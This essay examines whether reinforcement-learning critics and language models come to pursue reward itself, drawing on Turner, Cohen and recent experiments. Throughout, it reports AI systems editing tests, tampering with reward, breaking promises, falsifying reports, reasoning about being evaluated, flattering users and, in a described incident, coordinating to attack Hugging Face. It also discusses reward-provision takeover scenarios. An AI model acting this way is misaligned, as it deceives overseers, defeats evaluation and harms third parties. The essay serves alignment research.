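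The salt experiment suggests how the robot could avoid this problem. It could apply its reward function to its world model's prediction that the charger will charge a low battery, and so go to the charger the first time its battery is low. A learned reward predictor would not be a safe substitute for the reward function, because if it were trained only with full batteries, it could make the same mistake as the critic.

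Most artificial critics have no equivalent of the rat's inborn response to salt. The 12 rats had never been salt-deficient before, but their ancestors had been many times, and evolution had adapted the species to that need. A critic that starts from random weights has no such history, and one that starts from a trained language model has only what the training text supplied. The salt experiment is therefore good evidence that a learner can value something before it has been rewarding, but it is poor evidence that a critic can do this for a kind of reward that its training didn't cover and its designers didn't anticipate.

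## Being trained to predict reward and trying to predict it

A rat that approaches the salt lever before tasting salt in its new state is using more than its record of past rewards. It is hard to say whether an artificial critic ever does the same, because "the critic predicts reward" can mean either that the critic was trained to predict reward or that it is trying to.

A critic is *trained to predict reward* if errors in its predictions shaped its weights. This is a fact about its history. A critic *tries to predict reward* if it represents how reward comes about and revises its estimates on any evidence about that, including evidence it gains without being rewarded. This is a fact about how it works now, and it doesn't imply that the critic has feelings or wishes. (In both phrases "reward" is short for future reward, because a critic estimates the return.)

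If an engineer typed the coin-and-wall critic's weights of 2 and 4 into a new program, the copy would score every picture exactly as the original does, even though prediction errors shaped only the original. Neither program represents why coins give reward.

The training algorithm doesn't determine how the trained system works either. In a discussion of Turner's essay on reward, one participant illustrated this with an example credited to Botvinick. A network repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which pays more often, and the REINFORCE algorithm makes rewarded choices more likely. If the left lever is better during training, a network with no input learns to pull it, and keeps pulling it even if the right lever becomes better afterward. A recurrent network has a memory and can take its past rewards as input. If the levers sometimes swapped during training, it learns to switch after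 a few failures, and it still does this after training, when its weights no longer change.

Suppose the better lever pays 80% of the time, the other pays 20%, and there is a 1% chance that they have just swapped. A failure is four times as likely after a swap, so each consecutive failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four, from 1:99 to 4:99, 16:99, 64:99 and then 256:99. An ideal player switches after the fourth failure, when the probability of a swap is 72%. The same algorithm can therefore produce a network that ignores evidence about reward and a network that uses it well. Ngo and colleagues cite a similar finding that networks trained without a world model still learned to predict the outcomes of their actions.

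### Four signs of trying

Researchers can rarely read a critic's workings directly, so they have to look for signs in what it does:

- *It distinguishes the source of reward from its companions.* When the coin moves away from the wall, the high estimate goes with the coin.
- *It revises its estimates when someone tells it that the rule has changed.* It doesn't need to collect the new rewards first.
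- *It extends the rule to cases it has never visited.*
- *It seeks information about reward.* If the evidence fits two rules, it asks a question or runs a test.

Consider a game in which every gem pays 10. After training, a notice appears on the screen announcing that red gems now pay double.

A critic that stores its values in a table can't use the notice. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner has to collect 22 red gems before the table's entry for red gems comes within 1 of the new value.

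A deep critic that reads a world model is harder to predict. Its input is the world model's encoding of the situation, which will probably change when the notice appears, because the notice helps to predict what the score counter will show. The critic's estimate may change too, but the direction and size of the change depend on weights it learned earlier. If its training included no notices, those weights are as uninformative as a rat's would be for a salt-deficiency signal that had always been zero. If it was trained on hundreds of different notices, it might respond correctly to this one.

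The third system is a language model asked to judge how much reward each situation will bring. Even if it was never trained to predict reward in this game, it can read the notice, immediately score a red gem at 20, give the same score to a red gem behind an unopened door, and reason about whether dark pink counts as red. Experiments are needed to show how reliably language models reason about reward, and a model that tries to predict reward may still be inaccurate. GPT-5 presumably tried to estimate how likely another model was to finish its mathematics problems correctly, and it did worse than a much smaller critic trained to do this.

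| Sign | Value table | Deep critic reading a world model | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes the source from its companions | Only in cases it has visited | If training separated them | If it knows the rule |
| Revises when told of a new rule | No | If training included similar notices | Can do so at once |
| Extends the rule to unvisited cases | No | By resemblance to familiar cases | Can apply the rule |
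| Seeks information about reward | No | Not by itself | Can ask |

The last sign applies to the whole agent, because a critic only outputs a number and something else has to act on it. The CoinRun agent that Armstrong and colleagues built comes close to showing this sign. It presented two candidate reward functions to a person and used the answer, although the researchers had designed that step. In one level, their standard agent stayed on the left to avoid monsters. The agent that had received the answer jumped straight to the coin, because monsters no longer matter once it has the reward.

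Another agent, EMPA, uses explicit hypotheses about how to win a video game. According to *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), if its most probable hypothesis is that the player wins when no diamonds are left, its planner finds every kind of object that can remove diamonds. It then gives a high value to states in which such an object is near a diamond, even if it has never won from there. This shows that values can come from a represented rule. But EMPA's programmers wrote the formula that turns the rule into values, so EMPA is not evidence that training would make a critic work this way.

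No single sign is conclusive evidence that a system is trying to predict reward. The salt-deficient rats revised a value without being rewarded, but probably through an inborn response that would not help with gems. A critic trained on many notices might have learned only to raise its estimate whenever the word "double" appears, and a notice that doubles a penalty would expose this. A system that is trying to predict reward can also fail a test because it falsely believes, for instance, that the red gem is orange. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) deals with this problem in navigation tasks by extracting the agent's beliefs and plans from its internal activity and judging its behaviour against those beliefs as well as the facts.

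### Knowing that something is rewarding without valuing it

In an agent with a separate world model and critic, the world model may predict that a red gem will add 20 to the score while the critic still values it at 10. If the agent chooses by the critic's estimates and can have either the red gem or a chest worth 12, it will take the chest. Someone who tested only the world model would find that it predicted the reward correctly and might wrongly conclude that the agent valued the gem at 20.

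This possibility led to a disagreement about one of Turner's examples, in which an agent has learned to like raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and could enter a maze to get a blueberry worth 100. One participant objected that an agent able to predict how the blueberry would change it must also be able to predict the reward, and that any sensible agent with a world model would then get the blueberry. The participant bet that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model, would do so. Another replied that such an agent plans using a learned value function, which need not agree with the reward it predicts.

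The answer depends on how the planner combines the two. A planner that looks n steps ahead can score a plan as

score = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

where each r̂ is a reward predicted by the model and V is the critic's estimate for the state at the end of the lookahead. Suppose the blueberry comes on the fifth step, γ is 0.9, and the critic gives every state in the maze a value of 0. A planner that looks five steps ahead scores the maze at 0.9⁴ × 100, or about 66, and enters. A planner that looks four steps ahead scores it at 0 and eats a raspberry, even if the world model would have predicted the blueberry correctly when asked about the fifth step. PlaNet has no critic and uses only predicted rewards, so it would also enter if it looked far enough ahead.

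Training can also close the gap by teaching the critic to use the world model's information. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, an essay from January 2026, describes a hypothetical chatbot with a world model that predicts the user's replies and a new critic that learns from human ratings. At first the critic may only detect whether the world model predicts a reply like "great". Later it may detect whether a draft answer agrees with what the world model represents as true, because people give low ratings to falsehoods they notice. But the world model also represents what the user believes, and agreement with those beliefs predicts ratings better.

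Suppose the user is right about 95% of questions and rates answers 1 if they match the user's own opinion and 0 otherwise. A critic that scores answers by their truth will mispredict the rating on the other 5% of questions, while a critic that scores them by the user's opinion will always be right. The essay argues that comparing an answer with the truth is about as complicated as comparing it with the user's opinion, so training should favour the second critic. That critic would track the user's opinion, which determines the rating, rather than truth, which is a proxy for it. Its developers had hoped for honesty, so in this case the proxy would have served them better. The example is simplified, and the essay notes that current language models have no such separate critic and that they start from human text, which probably helps them behave well.

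### Turner's argument about selection

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that a system selected for getting reward need not end up pursuing it. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection for reward is equally selection for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Selection alone therefore does not explain why the agent would come to care about reward in particular. Similarly, evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but people do not generally make it their aim.

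Turner describes training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were probably about trash and cans. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but training hasn't strengthened any computation that aims at the button. Turner compares a robot that thinks about reward early in training to one that thinks about the colour of the walls. If the room is blue, putting trash away leads to blue walls as reliably as it leads to reward, but nobody expects the robot to learn to pursue blue walls.

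Christiano objected that there is strong reason to expect gradient descent to find a policy of choosing whatever should bring the most reward, because that policy will tend to get more reward than a policy of completing the task. Training could produce this policy even if it isn't there at the start, just as training led GPT-3 to represent the meanings of words, which it didn't do at first. Turner replied that an agent rewarded for leaving mazes needs to represent exits and walls to choose its moves, but not the place in the computer where the reward is stored. This is convincing for a maze in which every exit gives the same reward, but less so where people give the ratings, because knowing what a rater likes would then help the agent to choose.

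Christiano also doubted that people are good evidence here. People often decline chances for intense reward, but Christiano thinks the brain does a lot besides reinforcement learning, and that theories deriving all human desires from reward fit poorly with things like the fear of death. If so, people might fail to pursue reward because of something that artificial learners lack. Byrnes answered that a reinforcement learner can contain a world model, an actor and many other components, and that the brain may be like this. But Byrnes would soften Turner's conclusion from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "it won't necessarily try". The analogy with evolution avoids Christiano's doubt about the brain because it concerns what selection produced, but Christiano thinks people do have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren.

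Turner's argument has become narrower over time. In 2023 Turner added a note saying that the argument concerns algorithms like PPO and REINFORCE, which train the actor without a world model. Turner also allows in the essay that agents may come to value reward as a weaker, secondary aim, and that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is what the tasks have in common. Turner made a larger concession in 2025, writing that the 2022 reply about blue walls had overlooked language models, which can already think about reward when reinforcement learning begins because they have read about it. Turner wrote that training on human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts", and that the question has to be settled by evidence.

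This removes much of the reason to think that language models will not come to pursue reward, but the point about selection still holds. The argument now supports Byrnes's weaker version of the conclusion.

Turner's argument also applies less directly to a critic than to an actor, because a critic is trained to output the amount of future reward. If the source of reward sometimes occurs in training without the features that usually accompany it, or they occur without it, representing the source reduces the critic's error. If they always occur together, representing the source doesn't reduce the error, and Turner's argument applies in full.

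### What a capable predictor might find out

A critic that tried to predict reward would avoid some of the mistakes described so far. Michael Cohen, who helped prove that agents which explore everything eventually destroy or incapacitate themselves, regards failures like the one in CoinRun as a lack of open-mindedness. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he says that an agent that had only ever found its goal on the right should try one explanation and change its behaviour according to the reward that follows. (It can't do this if it no longer receives rewards after training.) He expects the most capable agents to be good at this, but thinks the result could be much worse than running past a coin.

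Cohen, Hutter and Osborne made the argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), which Cohen and Hutter summarised in an article for The Conversation. In their example, a magic box displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1, and is always right. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Every past reward fits both the hypothesis that reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is the number the camera sees, so training can't favour one over the other, however long it goes on.

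The agent could test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the paper, since that is what the camera sees. The agent would then know that the box's number only correlates with its reward, and would try to control what the camera sees. Writing a better reward function would not prevent this, because the box is already perfect. Any reward has to reach the agent through some physical process, and the agent may be able to interfere with that process.

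The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its surroundings, including where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the box hypothesis over the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
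5. An agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do anything that we have no theoretical reason to think impossible, such as gaining lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat people in a contest for control, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that aims to control the signal. Cohen and his colleagues add the last two and conclude that such an agent would probably kill everyone. More energy could always help protect the camera slightly better, so the agent would compete with people for all of it.

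A small calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of p. If that hypothesis is right, the agent can gain 0.4 at each of the N steps that remain by showing the camera a 1. Without discounting, a test that costs c is worth running if 0.4pN is greater than c. With c at 1:

| Probability of the camera hypothesis | Steps left | Expected gain | Worth testing? |
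|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 200 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | No |
| One in a billion | 1,000 | 0.0000004 | No |

The agent therefore has no reason to run the test if it looks only a short way ahead or is almost certain about the box from the start.

#### Objections

Turner and others who share that view would deny that the agent is trying to get reward. Cohen responds by imagining an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what earns points in each new game, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of success. Someone objected that a player might want a high score for some other reason, such as enjoying the game. Cohen replied that the player's deeper reason makes no difference to how it plays.

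That is true within the game, but the reason matters once the player can alter the score. People on a diet use their bathroom scales as evidence and don't want to tamper with them, because they are already sure that they care about their weight and not the reading. Cohen would describe this as a very strong bias towards one hypothesis, and he says much the same of a chess program that "just wants to win". On his account, the objection amounts to denying the third assumption.

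Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for chess programs. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess is very simple, while the alternative has to describe a planet and a computer that simulates the game. But he expects most useful agents to work in the real world and to have detailed models of computers and cameras, so the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees would add little complexity. An interviewer suggested putting a piece of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that the number on the paper is not its goal. Cohen replied that this message would have to reach the agent too, for example through a button press. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button, which is only slightly more complicated. He thinks it might be worth studying whether many such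 additions could make the camera hypothesis implausible enough.

Another objection is that an agent can know what produces reward without valuing it. Someone who discussed the argument with Cohen described a monk who correctly predicts that narcotics would feel better than any meditation but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. Similarly, an actor-critic agent's world model might represent reward as depending on the camera while its critic still assigned higher value to a better world. Cohen's argument applies directly to agents that choose actions by their predicted reward. For other agents, it needs the assumption that what they learn about reward changes what they value. This assumption holds if the critic tries to predict reward, because it would then revise its estimates as soon as the paper test was over.

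Cohen also rejects the comparison with evolution. Evolution is slow and acts only on what actually happens, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a world model could generate imaginary situations in which a proxy and reward diverge, and correct the policy before it encountered them. This is a good reason to expect future training to be better than evolution at removing proxies, but this correction works only if the model predicts reward correctly in those situations.

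Developers could also build agents that deliberately violate one of the assumptions, and Cohen has proposed several. An agent that maximizes reward only over the next hour has little time to take over anything, although it might manage to stop the clock that times the hour. Another design seals the agent in a room with its operator and ends the episode before the door opens. A third acts on the worst of the plausible hypotheses and hands control to a human mentor when every option looks bad. All three designs limit what the agent can be used for.

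*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) offers design principles that would leave the agent with no incentive to tamper. Under one of them, the agent evaluates each predicted future with its present reward function. It gains nothing by rewriting that function to return 1 for everything, because it still evaluates the result with the present one. Under a similar principle, the agent applies the function to its beliefs about the world instead of the raw camera image, which removes the incentive to feed the function false inputs. An agent that believed the box still showed 0.6 would gain nothing by holding a 1 up to the camera. But the function has to refer to the box, and if the agent learns the function from past rewards, those rewards are equally consistent with a function that refers to the camera image.

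## Whether language models reason about their own reward

Most deployed language models have no separate critic when they act, so any estimate of how well an answer will do must come from the model that writes it, in either its written reasoning or its internal activity. That estimate might track success at the task, a proxy for that success, or the judgment of the *grader*, which is whatever scores the output (a reward model, a set of automatic tests or another language model).

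Suppose a coding model rewrites a test that its program fails. It may value reward as an end. It may want reward as a means, for instance because it expects developers to retrain a model that scores badly. Or it may have a habit that once paid, and rewrite tests without representing reward at all. A single observation can't separate these explanations, but they predict different responses to new information:

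| | Learns that the grader now rewards something else | Learns that reward no longer serves its other aims |
|---|---|---|
| Values reward as an end | Changes its behaviour | Keeps seeking reward |
| Uses reward as a means | Changes its behaviour | Stops seeking reward |
| Has a habit | Carries on | Carries on |

A model whose only goal is to do the task well may also change its behaviour in the middle column, because it may treat the grader's preferences as evidence of what people want. A good experiment has to rule out this explanation.

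### An early test of tampering

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a Claude model on a series of tasks with exploitable flaws, ending with one where it could change its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Turner thinks this supports the 2022 prediction that reinforcement learning will not produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal, since this model almost never took an easy opportunity to raise its own reward.

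The low rate is good evidence that the model had no strong drive to tamper. It is weaker evidence about the milder possibility that a model chooses ordinary actions because it expects them to score well. Turner acknowledges this gap and adds that nobody can reliably test why a model took an action. The experiment is also from 2024, and developers have greatly increased the amount of reinforcement learning since then.

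### Exploiting biases that training never rewarded

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model would act on information about reward that it had only read. They gave a model documents about the biases of reward models, which are features that make reward models score an answer too highly. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited the ones they had held out of that training.

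Suppose the documents report that reward models overrate poems that mention the sea, recipes with too much salt, and letters that end with a proverb. Training rewards the model for mentioning the sea in poems and oversalting recipes, but never for ending letters with proverbs. If the model had learned only two separate habits, they would not lead it to add proverbs to letters. The three behaviors are connected only by the documents' claim that reward models overrate them, so a model that starts adding proverbs is probably using some representation of what reward models rate too highly.

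This makes the experiment the clearest test so far of whether a learner responds to rewards it has never received. The salt-deprived rats also valued something before it had rewarded them, but they probably relied on an inborn response to salt. The language model had no inborn response to what reward models score highly, so it had to learn this from text. It used the information it was given and extended the rule to new cases, which are two of the four signs of trying to predict reward.

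The researchers supplied the documents and then rewarded the model for acting on them, so the experiment shows that a language model can learn a general policy of pleasing reward models, but not that ordinary training produces one. It also doesn't show why the model pleases them, because a model that valued reward for its own sake and a model that had learned the rule "do whatever reward models are reported to like" would both exploit the held-out biases.

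### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ability in models that had not been through such a set-up. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training.

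The researchers changed what the model believed about its grader by training it to predict the text of invented documents. For each claim about the grader, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, all written as if the claim were true. This training involved no reward. They did not put the claim in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved it or recognised the set-up as a test. They also excluded descriptions of AI systems acting on the claim, because the model might simply have imitated them.

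Early trials ran into the problem of a model that treats the grader as a clue. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it read that EU law requires a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and it adopted the style. So in the main experiments the documents always set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants style A and users want style B, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

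gap = (rate of A when the grader wants A and users want B) − (rate of A when the grader wants B and users want A)

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of coding tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

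They then tested four o3 checkpoints on harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at learning from documents, those other gaps should have grown too. The grader gap clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

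A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version swapped them. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
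|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Habit could explain that rate, since finishing tasks had presumably earned reward throughout training, but it doesn't explain the fall to 9%, which followed from documents alone. Both versions of the documents made honesty a prominent topic, so that alone doesn't explain the difference in results. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave a similar result.

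The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until they learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. After this training, the models' choice between two ways of writing a list depended more on which one the grader preferred. The average gap in favour of the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the gpt-oss-120b model and from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. Learning only to edit test files should not have had this effect, and the documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model seems to have learned something much more general.

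These results largely answer the objection that Marks and colleagues had built the behaviour they found into their model, although the o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also depends on documents that change only the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents repeatedly before they worked, so if a new model showed no gap, it would be hard to tell whether the model ignored its grader or the documents had failed.

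The method cannot distinguish reward as an end from reward as a means, because behaviour would follow beliefs about the grader in either case. The results also do not meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which would rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without reward. o3 still finished the task when it broke its promise, and the choice of quotation marks does not affect whether a program works.

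### What o3 wrote about grading

A simpler experiment comes closer to Turner's definition. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the task is to give an odd or even number, as specified in the prompt, but a hint indicates that the grader rewards the other kind. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It sometimes did so even when the prompt described this as misaligned behaviour or the hint was in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. Warnings that people would review its reasoning did not stop it completely, and in some cases it reasoned that the warning must be a bluff.

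One commenter argued that this suggests the model wanted reward as an end, because a model with a hidden long-term aim would not reveal itself so easily. The experimenter replied that training up to that point had put little pressure on the model to look well behaved, so even a model that wanted reward only as a means would have had little reason to hide it. The experimenter thinks nobody can currently tell whether the model wanted reward as an end or as a means. That seems right, because the test never varies whether reward would serve some further aim.

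Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied the same training run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They define *metagaming* as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model was given. Metagaming became more common during training, in tests of both capabilities and alignment. One narrower form, in which the model writes that it may be in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in such tests, although this part of training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a task where reasoning length stayed about the same.

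In another task, the model learned that a high score would prevent its deployment, and its reasoning about being evaluated increased over training. This reasoning did not increase in a version where a low score would prevent deployment, which gave the model no reason to underperform. A fixed verbal habit should have appeared in both versions, so the difference suggests that the reasoning had some connection with the choice the model faced.

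A model's mention of reward in its reasoning is weak evidence that it aims for reward. Turner points out that a model may use "reward" as loose shorthand for doing well, or because it was trained on many texts in which AI systems talk that way. Reasoning about reward also doesn't always predict what a model does. In one alignment task, o3 reasoned about more possible sources of reward as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

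A model that doesn't write about its grader may still be considering it. Over the rest of o3's training, metagaming in a task about falsifying logs fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model became more honest or stopped writing such thoughts down. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

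Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that models can represent a grader without mentioning it. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The second result is more informative because it indicates that the representation was helping the model earn reward.

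### Agents that wanted to understand their scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym on thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

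METR had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the difference between 97 and 89 is too small to establish which motive mattered more. The circumstances are better evidence. Many of the agents had concluded, often correctly, that their own task was impossible, so there was no proper solution to steal. They had already worked out the *flag*, a piece of data that an agent submits as proof of success. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they did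 not think submitting it would be enough. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the flag alone would have earned the agents full marks.

These agents tried to predict how they would be scored, and they spent days acting on a false belief about the scorer that they had formed from reading. They would have done better by habitually submitting the right answer than by reasoning as they did.

It is less clear why the agents wanted a good score. Some risked their own results so that others could learn about the scorer, which is odd if each valued only its own score. But several of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves, and one noted that its prospects were close to zero. Another agent withdrew from a similar experiment because the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit. An evaluation score also need not affect training. If high scores correlated with reward during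 training, an agent that values scores for their own sake is pursuing a proxy for reward, however carefully it reasons about the scorer.

### Habits that persist when they no longer work

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (nostalgebraist, 2026) distinguishes habits from the pursuit of reward by whether behaviour changes with the evidence. Claude Fable 5 has verbal mannerisms that probably pleased the language models that judged its answers in training. When a user objects to them, Fable can explain accurately why they don't work on that user, but it keeps using them. A model trying to please the user, or to satisfy a judge who cared about the user's opinion, would have stopped. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents kept changing their approach as they learned more.

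nostalgebraist proposes that models pursue reward mainly in situations that look graded, such as a self-contained problem with a checkable answer, and that in everyday use one mostly sees the habits. As evidence, the essay compares METR's tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not give it a meaningful score, with the author's own daily use of the same model, in which it never seemed to cheat. One of the researchers behind the o3 studies objected that this gives too much weight to personal experience, and that other users do catch models cheating on routine programming work. nostalgebraist accepted that this was plausible, since the essay's main claim is that behaviour depends on context, and described the idea as untested but easy to test.

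The same model may respond to a grader in one setting and follow old habits in another, and other findings partly support this idea. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, far below the rates in its alignment tests. These figures include only what the models wrote down. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, and make no claims about how their models behave elsewhere.

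### Graders that write out their reasons

A model that follows its grader will also follow the grader's mistakes, so it matters what graders respond to. Older reward models read an answer and output a number directly, while many newer ones are language models that write out reasons before they judge. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) compared the two kinds. On mathematical reasoning, most of the models that output a number directly were right about 70% of the time, while those that write out reasons were right more than 90% of the time. Overall, however, most of the top performers were models that output a number directly.

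A model's written reasons can also be wrong when its verdict is right. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, collected human experts' reasons for preferring one answer to another and split them into separate points. They then measured the share of these points that each model's reasons matched. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini matched only about half as many of the experts' points. The best of the 19 models matched about 40% of the points.

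In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred the response that kept to the limit and named the game. o3-mini chose the same response, but its stated reasons were the emoji, the neat labels and the response's statement that it was under 100 characters. o3-mini did not check the length, and its reasons matched none of the experts' four points, while o3's matched three. The statement about length is a proxy for meeting the limit, and a model trained with such a grader could learn to make the statement whether or not it is true.

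Training a reward model only on its verdicts made its reasons worse, so the researchers multiplied two scores together:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (score for matching the experts' reasons)

A correct verdict with a reasons score of 0.25 now gets a reward of 0.25, and a wrong verdict gets none, however good its reasons are. With this change, agreement with the experts' reasons rose from 25% to 37%. The new reward model also scored 3% and 7% higher than one trained on verdicts alone on two judgement benchmarks, and a chatbot trained with the new model improved by 7% on creative writing.

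The measure records only whether a model lists the experts' reasons, not whether those reasons produced its verdict. A model could learn to write a good list and still base its verdict on the emoji. The same doubt applies to critics that reason before they estimate value, such as the one Shan and colleagues built, particularly if training checks only the final estimate. A direct test would be to lengthen the advertisement past the limit, leave the announcement in place, and see whether the score falls.

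## Whether further training pulls a critic towards reward itself

A grader that trusts a text's claim about its own length, as o3-mini did, will probably make the same mistake again, and a critic trained on its verdicts could learn to predict this. Mistakes of this kind are the basis of an argument that proxies are temporary, because further training will replace them with something that predicts reward more accurately. The argument has four premises:

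1. Training favours critics that predict reward better.
2. The people or models that give the reward make predictable mistakes.
3. A critic that also predicts those mistakes does better than one that tracks what the developers hoped to encourage.
4. Predicting the mistakes is not much harder to learn.

If all four hold, a long enough training run will remove good proxies, such as honesty, as well as bad ones, such as the wall in CoinRun.

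### How agreement with the user displaces honesty

Towards_Keeperhood, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment, makes this argument in *What Values May an AI Learn?* with the example of the chatbot whose critic can judge a draft answer either by its truth or by whether the user believes it. Suppose the user rates an answer 1 if they believe it and 0 if they don't, and the drafts fall into four groups:

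| Draft answer | Share of drafts | Rating | Critic that values truth | Critic that values agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the user believes it | 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False, and the user notices | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False, but the user believes it | 6% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True, but the user disbelieves it | 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The critic that values truth is wrong about 10% of drafts, and the critic that values agreement is never wrong. To follow the change from one to the other, let the critic give every draft a value of 1 and then subtract penalties:

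V = 1 − a (if the draft is false) − b (if the user disbelieves it)

An honest critic has a = 1 and b = 0. When the user believes a false answer, this critic predicts 0 but the rating is 1, so training lowers a. When the user rejects a true answer, the critic predicts 1 but the rating is 0, so training raises b. With a learning rate of 0.1 and updates averaged over all drafts, the penalties a and b are both about 0.5 after 140 updates. After 460 updates, a is about 0.1 and b is about 0.9.

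A critic that starts with both penalties at zero never learns the honest pattern. Its penalty for falsehood rises to 0.38 after about 40 updates, because the user notices most false answers, and then falls back towards zero. The penalty for disbelief is larger from the first update. Towards_Keeperhood also suspects that the honest pattern might never form, and warns that a real critic would learn something much messier than two separate penalties.

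### How far the premises hold

The argument holds only if the user's mistakes follow a pattern. If the user pressed the wrong button at random 10% of the time, the best estimate would be 0.9 for an answer they liked and 0.1 for one they disliked, and the critic would have nothing further to learn. Towards_Keeperhood argues that patterned mistakes are unavoidable but does not measure them. Even if developers had tools that could check an AI's honesty perfectly, a more capable AI might learn enough psychology to predict exactly what would persuade a person to rate it highly.

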